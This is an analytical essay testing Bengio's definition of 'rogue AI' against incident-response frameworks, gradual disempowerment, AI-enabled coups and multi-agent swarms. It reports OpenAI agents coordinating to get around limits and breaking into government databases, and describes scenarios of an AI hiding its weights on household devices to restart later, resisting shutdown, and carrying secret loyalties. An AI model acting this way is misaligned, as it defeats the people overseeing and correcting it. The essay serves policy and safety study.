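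The incidents only partly support the stronger claim, examined in The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, that capable AI systems may become difficult to control. They show that a leading company can miss repeated signs of trouble in its own laboratory, and that agents can organise themselves in ways nobody planned. They don't show agents resisting a determined attempt to stop them, because OpenAI made no such attempt until 19 July and contained them soon afterwards. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Anyone could run an open-source model without safeguards, and its developer would have no way to switch it off.

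Furze takes a middle position. He thinks that none of these incidents involved a rogue AI, and that this is why they should worry us. The break-ins to government databases probably support his view best, since the agents' task was only to collect some data.

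## What does the definition make clearer, and what does it hide?

Bengio's definition of a rogue AI covers both an agent that obeys a murderer and a company's misaligned agent, because either could kill people on the same scale. Grouping them is helpful when both require the same response, but when they require different ones, the label doesn't show what people most need to know, which is whether the agent is obedient or misaligned.

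### Solving alignment would not be enough

Bengio's definition makes it easier to see why AI might be dangerous even if alignment research succeeds. Somebody could still build a harmful system on purpose, or skip the safe method because it was slower or more expensive. In his 2023 post, Bengio writes that even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it isn't clear how we could prevent people from building potentially rogue AI as well. One commenter on the post at LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, said that this point was rarely discussed and "in want of a champion".

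The definition isn't strictly necessary here, because people who worry about misuse can make the same point without the term "rogue AI". It mainly helps people avoid a mistake. A company that sees misalignment as the danger from machines and misuse as a matter for the police could solve misalignment and conclude that powerful agents were now safe.

The point also doesn't hold in every scenario. Suppose researchers find a reliable alignment method and all the leading companies use it. A murderer who builds his own agent would then face many aligned agents, most of them probably more capable than his, that could hunt for it and help repair the damage. Solving alignment might be nearly enough in that case, unless one agent could spread a virus faster than all the others could help people make a vaccine.

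### A common interest for rival states

Bengio thinks even opposing countries such as the United States, China and Russia have a reason to agree on a treaty, because a rogue AI "may be dangerous for the whole of humanity". He compares this with the fear of nuclear war, which he says probably motivated the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate over their weapons. His definition suits the argument because it describes harm to humanity without assigning blame. Governments that negotiated over "misuse" might spend their time arguing about whose use of AI was wrong.

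The argument works well for the climate agent, whose virus would kill people everywhere, and for an agent that terrorists release. It works less well for weapons, because a state that used autonomous weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people on another continent would get the result it wanted, even though the weapons would be a rogue AI by Bengio's definition.

Governments can also agree about the danger and still race one another, because each may trust its own laboratories more than its rival's and decide that staying ahead is safest. Bengio's proposal in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* faces a similar problem of trust. He wants a group of democracies to fund independent non-profit laboratories that would build AI to defend humanity against rogue AIs. The laboratories would keep much of their research secret so that criminals and rogue AIs couldn't use it to get around the defences. Bengio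 would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance, but a government outside the group would want to check that they were obeying, and the secrecy would make this harder.

The common interest is probably strongest once an AI has escaped. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that AI systems in a major incident would almost certainly spread across borders. No country could then contain them without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

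### Acting before anyone knows the cause

If an agent is cutting the power to hospitals, the people trying to stop it may not learn for weeks whether a criminal sent it or its training went wrong. A definition that doesn't depend on the cause seems well suited to such an emergency. Gruetzemacher's framework is a good test of this idea because he recommends different responses to different kinds of incident.

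He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, a response plan is no use and people can only prepare in advance. He divides the extremely costly incidents into two kinds:

| | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | An AI system intentionally undermines human control | Control fails for systemic reasons, for example because many AI systems interact faster than people can follow |
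| Recommended response | Officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the AI is contained | Automatic "circuit breakers" slow systems down or disconnect them, and people can reset them quickly |
| Existing model | Escalation in nuclear strategy | Trading halts on stock exchanges and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors |
| Mildest measures | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Kill switches and compulsory human checks |
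| Most severe measures | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Responders therefore do need to know something about the cause, mainly whether the AI is working against them. That is different from whether a human wanted the harm. If a murderer tells his agent to resist shutdown, and another agent resists because of a flaw in its training, both incidents are adversarial and call for escalation. Nobody wanted the second agent to resist, so its resistance is an accident in the wide sense, but Gruetzemacher classes it as adversarial rather than accidental.

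A wrong guess could do serious harm. In one of his examples, an AI splits up its weights, hides the pieces on thousands of household devices, and leaves behind a program that follows the news and restarts the AI when people begin to relax their defences. Responders who treated this as an accident and reset their circuit breakers would still face the same threat. The opposite mistake would be to shut down a country's networks for weeks because of a malfunction that a quick reset could have fixed.

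It may also be hard to tell the two kinds apart in time. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, though he acknowledges that recognising the difference is very important. He designed one of his accidental scenarios to be hard to recognise. In it, AI systems throughout a country's infrastructure interact in ways that resemble a deliberate attack, although no system has a strategy of attacking. The Hugging Face incident had features of both kinds. Nobody planned the cooperation between OpenAI's agents, but the agents also worked hard to get around the limits on them. Confusing the two kinds would have done little harm in that case, because OpenAI could stop its test runs.

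Gruetzemacher says the response should still work when detection and verification are poor. This is plausible for less disruptive measures such as isolating one data centre, which would interrupt either kind of incident. It is much less plausible for shutting down the power supply, which could deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care. He wants extremely high confidence and the highest political authorisation before anyone takes that step. Responders can therefore begin without knowing the cause, but they need to know more about it before taking more drastic measures.

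The human origin also matters in some emergencies. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover an agent that still obeys a murderous owner, because such an agent isn't outside everyone's control, and the police would do best to find the owner. Even if the agent no longer obeys anyone, responders have to keep the danger from returning after they contain it. A malicious owner could start a second agent, whereas a flaw in training would probably affect every copy of the same model.

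### Different origins call for different prevention

Preventing a rogue AI requires acting before it exists, so people need to know where one might come from. Some of the measures in Bengio's 2023 post address only one origin. He recommends reducing poverty and injustice and offering education and mental health care to everyone on Earth, so that fewer people might want to commit genocide. None of this would stop a careful laboratory's AI from learning the wrong goal. *Risks from AI Overview*, a summary of the paper by Hendrycks and his colleagues, also makes separate recommendations for each source of risk. These include regulation and international coordination to slow a race between competitors, and audits, several layers of defence and better information security for organisations that might be careless.

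The next table compares five common measures against three origins of rogue AI. In the malicious case, somebody wants a catastrophe. In the careless case, nobody wants one, but somebody gives a dangerous order, cuts corners or ignores a warning. In the technical case, people take reasonable care and the system still has a harmful goal or a serious fault. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tried these measures against an agent that could kill a large part of humanity.

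| Measure | Malicious origin | Careless origin | Technical origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Strong, because fewer people can give the order, though a state or a thief might get around them | Moderate, because there are fewer careless users but the approved laboratories can also be careless | Weak, because the fault can arise in an approved laboratory |
| Alignment research | Mixed, because an AI may refuse the order or may follow it more reliably | Strong if the AI works out what people meant and warns them | Strong, because this is the problem it tries to solve |
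| Testing before release | Moderate, because it shows what a criminal could do with the model, but a malicious builder won't test | Strong if somebody acts on the results | Moderate, because a harmful goal may not show up until later |
| Liability | Weak against the murderer, stronger against a company that made his work easy | Strong if the penalty exceeds the savings | Weak, because the developer was already careful |
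| Incident response | Stop the agent and find the person, who could start another | Stop the agent, probably with help from the person who started it | Stop or restrict every copy that may have the same fault |

Alignment research is only a mixed defence against malicious people because it may align a system only with its user. Methods that make the system also account for other people's interests help more, but someone who builds their own system can leave them out.

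Testing has to establish both whether somebody could use a model to cause harm and whether the model might cause harm by itself. The Center for AI Safety newsletter that summarised Bengio's post also describes a Google DeepMind framework that separates these questions. A model that always refuses to make a weapon might do well on the second question but still have knowledge that a criminal could extract. If a laboratory reported only that its model "wasn't rogue", outsiders wouldn't know which question it had answered.

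Liability should work best on careless companies, but it is hardest to get right for them. A company that risked a catastrophe might reason like the corporations in Bengio's analogy, which pollute and pay the fine. Compensation couldn't solve this, because no company could pay for a billion deaths, and there may be no courts left to award it. Penalizing companies for breaking safety rules, before anyone is hurt, is therefore more likely to deter them.

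The definition leaves out the information that this table depends on, but Bengio's argument includes it. He discusses malicious, careless and technical routes separately, and in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* he also sorts harms by whose intentions conflict. A murderer with an obedient AI is misaligned with society, while an AI that has escaped control is misaligned with both its operator and society. He uses "rogue AI" for dangerous systems of both kinds. This omission leads to bad policy only if someone chooses preventive measures based on the label alone.

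The columns overlap somewhat, so treating the origins together isn't always wrong. Gruetzemacher suggests monitoring the equipment used to engineer organisms, which would make it harder for both an escaped AI and terrorists to obtain a pathogen.

### Harm without a rogue agent

Bengio's definition requires an autonomous AI system that behaves catastrophically. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could permanently lose its influence without any such system. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they have always needed people.

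One of their examples is that people in rich places can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers, baristas and others work to supply it, mostly for their own benefit. The customers can pay because they also do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. If AI systems did nearly all the work more cheaply, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to supply what workers wanted.

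Companies that kept human workers and managers would lose to companies that didn't. Strikes would no longer put pressure on anyone. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to give its citizens a say, and rich AI companies could influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. Kulveit and colleagues think these effects would reinforce one another. In what the researchers call relative disempowerment, people might remain well off while controlling a shrinking part of a booming economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many couldn't meet their basic needs.

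Every AI system in this account could do exactly what its owner wanted, and none would have to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Some of the systems might be potentially rogue under Bengio's Claim 2, since a superintelligent profit-maximiser doesn't have humanity's well-being among its goals. But the harm that all the systems would already be doing through their ordinary work is a different problem from what that one might do one day.

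*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares the second path to climate change, in which minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a major effect.

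Kasirzadeh's thought experiment is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh argues that problems like these could make one another worse and spread between the economy, politics and the military. Someone who checked each event separately against Bengio's definition might conclude that none involved a rogue AI, because no single event would be harmful enough.

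Bengio's definition doesn't require a sudden event, so an agent that poisoned most of humanity over 30 years would be rogue. The definition excludes gradual disempowerment because no particular system does the damage, and it excludes most of Kasirzadeh's disruptions because each is too small. A rogue AI could still trigger the collapse she describes. The disruptions would also make it easier for an AI to become potentially rogue, since a society without reliable news or working hospitals is easier to destroy.

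*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh both assume that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. This is a fair criticism of Kulveit and colleagues in particular. They say that small, steady improvements would be enough, but those improvements have to continue until machines can replace people in almost every role. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their influence. Large-scale redistribution of income would also weaken the economic part of the argument. Kasirzadeh's scenario seems less exposed to the objection, because fragile institutions might collapse long before AI could do everyone's job.

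This omission doesn't seem to be a fault in Bengio's definition, which was meant to describe only one danger. It becomes a problem when people treat rogue AI as the whole of the catastrophic danger. Kulveit and colleagues say that current discussion largely focuses on two scenarios, deliberate misuse and abrupt action by misaligned systems. "Rogue AI, whatever the origin" covers the catastrophic cases of both when the AI acts autonomously, so it can seem to cover every catastrophic danger when it doesn't.

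The passive form of "loss of control" includes gradual disempowerment, but this doesn't settle what to do about it. Gruetzemacher classifies it as an accidental incident, for which he recommends circuit breakers. These suit a crash that takes minutes, but in a society that has depended on AI for years, disconnecting it would cut off services that people no longer know how to provide themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends addressing gradual loss of control mostly downstream of the technology, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs.

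### An AI that loyally helps a few people seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do all these jobs would remove that limit. Davidson and colleagues name three factors that raise the risk:

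- AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, for example if a head of state insisted that military robots put his commands first.
- They could have secret loyalties and pretend to serve the law while working for somebody else.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to powerful abilities such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

In their short story, Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to develop superintelligence. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and secretly make every later system loyal to him. The military tests the new systems and finds nothing wrong. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

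It is hard to say whether Reeves's robots are rogue. They act autonomously, but they may not have killed anyone, and the United States has only about 4% of the world's population. If Reeves went on to rule the world permanently, the harm might be large enough to meet Bengio's definition. The robots would then be rogue, but the term wouldn't convey that they did everything Reeves wanted. It would also draw attention to the robots, although Reeves is the person to stop.

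This loss does come from the definition, which covers the harm and the system's autonomy but not who gains power. Bengio's 2025 division of catastrophic risks into three kinds avoids the problem by listing strong actors who gather power and rogue AIs as separate risks.

Davidson and colleagues partly support treating human and AI seizures of power together. They write that their scenarios carry over largely "like-for-like" to an AI takeover, and that many of the defences are the same. Audits for secret loyalties, monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and security against insiders who tamper with training could all help against a human or an AI seeking power.

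Access limits are an important exception. Bengio expects them to reduce the risk of rogue AI in proportion to the number of people they exclude. But in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* he warns that if only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls those laboratories may hold too much power. This is close to the third of Davidson and colleagues' risk factors. A government that thought only about rogue AI might restrict access to a single project and so create the kind of position that Reeves abuses. Bengio wants several laboratories in several countries partly to avoid this.

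A definition that ignores origin also helps with a case from the discussion under Davidson and colleagues' post. Suppose a man leads a coup and thinks he is in charge, but the AI systems obey him only while he is useful and are bound to win in the end. One participant asks whether this is a human takeover or an AI takeover. Under Bengio's definition, we could call the systems potentially rogue without deciding who was using whom.

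The participants also disagree about whether preventing a coup could make an AI takeover more likely. One reasons that if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, a coup that came first and ended the race between AI developers might be the better outcome. Another replies that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI with enormous power while most humans opposed them, and a misaligned AI could then easily keep that power for itself. On that view, an attempted coup could itself lead to a rogue AI, so it makes sense to keep both dangers in mind even if they need different names.

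### One system or many

Bengio's Definition 1 describes "an autonomous AI system", which fits a single superintelligence better than a group of agents. One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios is a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and household devices. The swarm is hard to eradicate because it is so widespread and adapts. If it shut down a continent's food supply, it would be strange to deny that rogue AI was involved just because no single agent could have done it.

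Bengio did consider multiple systems. His 2023 post includes AIs that learn from thousands of copies of themselves and AIs that compete with one another, and in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* he imagines cyberattacks with millions of coordinated computer viruses. The impression of a single machine therefore comes more from the definition's wording than from his argument. The easiest fix is to write "one or more systems", as Bengio and colleagues do in their definition of loss of control.

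This repair needs a limit. If any collection of AI systems could count as a rogue AI, the automated economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* would count too, and the term would cover almost every way AI could do enormous harm. One possible limit is to count a group only if its members act together towards a goal. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would mostly qualify, because they shared information and divided up the work, while companies' AI systems that merely competed in the same market would not. But this limit would also exclude a swarm that caused a famine without any coordination, and cases like that were part of the repair's appeal.

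### How likely is it, and who is defending?

Definition 1 requires only that an AI *could* cause a catastrophe, so a one-in-a-billion chance and a near certainty both satisfy it. Bengio's later formula accounts for likelihood by multiplying probabilities, so the omission matters mainly when people use the definition without the formula. The Center for AI Safety newsletter made the definition more misleading by leaving out "potentially", which can suggest that a system has already done something wrong. That problem comes purely from how people use the definition, as does the habit of calling an AI "rogue" to shift blame from its maker.

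A more serious objection appeared in 2023 in a comment under the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter argued that Bengio had given reasons to think that people could build superhuman rogue AIs and that some would, but had not shown that such an AI would be catastrophic for people who by then had superhuman or nearly superhuman AI of their own.

The commenter suggested four ways to complete the argument:

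- Alignment might be so hard that nobody could build an AI trustworthy enough to fight the rogue one.
- It might be easier in practice to create an AI that destroys the world than one that prevents this.
- Destruction might simply need less intelligence than prevention. In a toy example, AIs with a collective IQ of 200 could destroy the world, but saving it would take 300.
- Careful people might hold back. If most companies obeyed a law against very powerful AI and one criminal group didn't, the criminals might have the strongest system.

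The last of these possibilities is awkward for Bengio, because he recommends slowing down the most dangerous research. A slowdown that everyone respected would give people time to prepare, but one that only careful people respected could weaken the defenders. The first possibility, that nobody can align a powerful AI, is also an argument against building the AIs that were supposed to be safe, as the commenter noted.

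One reply raised two difficulties for this objection. If AI systems soon learn to build better AI systems, their abilities could grow so quickly that a rogue AI would meet a world much like that of 2023. Defensive AIs might also be at a disadvantage, because they have to be safe and a rogue AI doesn't. Another reply was that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had included the missing step in his argument by asking separately whether rogue AI would lead to catastrophic harm.

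A few months after the post, Bengio gave his own answer in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, which he calls a "Plan B" for when regulation fails. He argues that when the enemy is smarter than any human, it makes sense to have help that is also smarter than any human. His network of laboratories would build that help. If the laboratories share their progress, a rogue AI that came from one of them would face several others at least as capable. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, so the defenders could also go rogue. He therefore accepts that defenders matter but doesn't show that they would win.

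To defend against rogue AI, Gruetzemacher recommends measures that rely on physical or mathematical limits that even a superintelligence couldn't get around. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic permit from equipment that humans control, and power stations could have shutdown switches that no hacker could override. He adds that an AI might decide against attempting a takeover if it expected these defences to work. This deterrent depends on the AI taking the defences seriously and weighing its chances before it acts.

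The objection applies to the definition as well as to Bengio's argument. Whether an AI "could" harm a large fraction of humanity depends on the defences it would meet. Definition 1 doesn't specify those defences, so two inspectors who assumed different ones might disagree about whether the same agent was potentially rogue.
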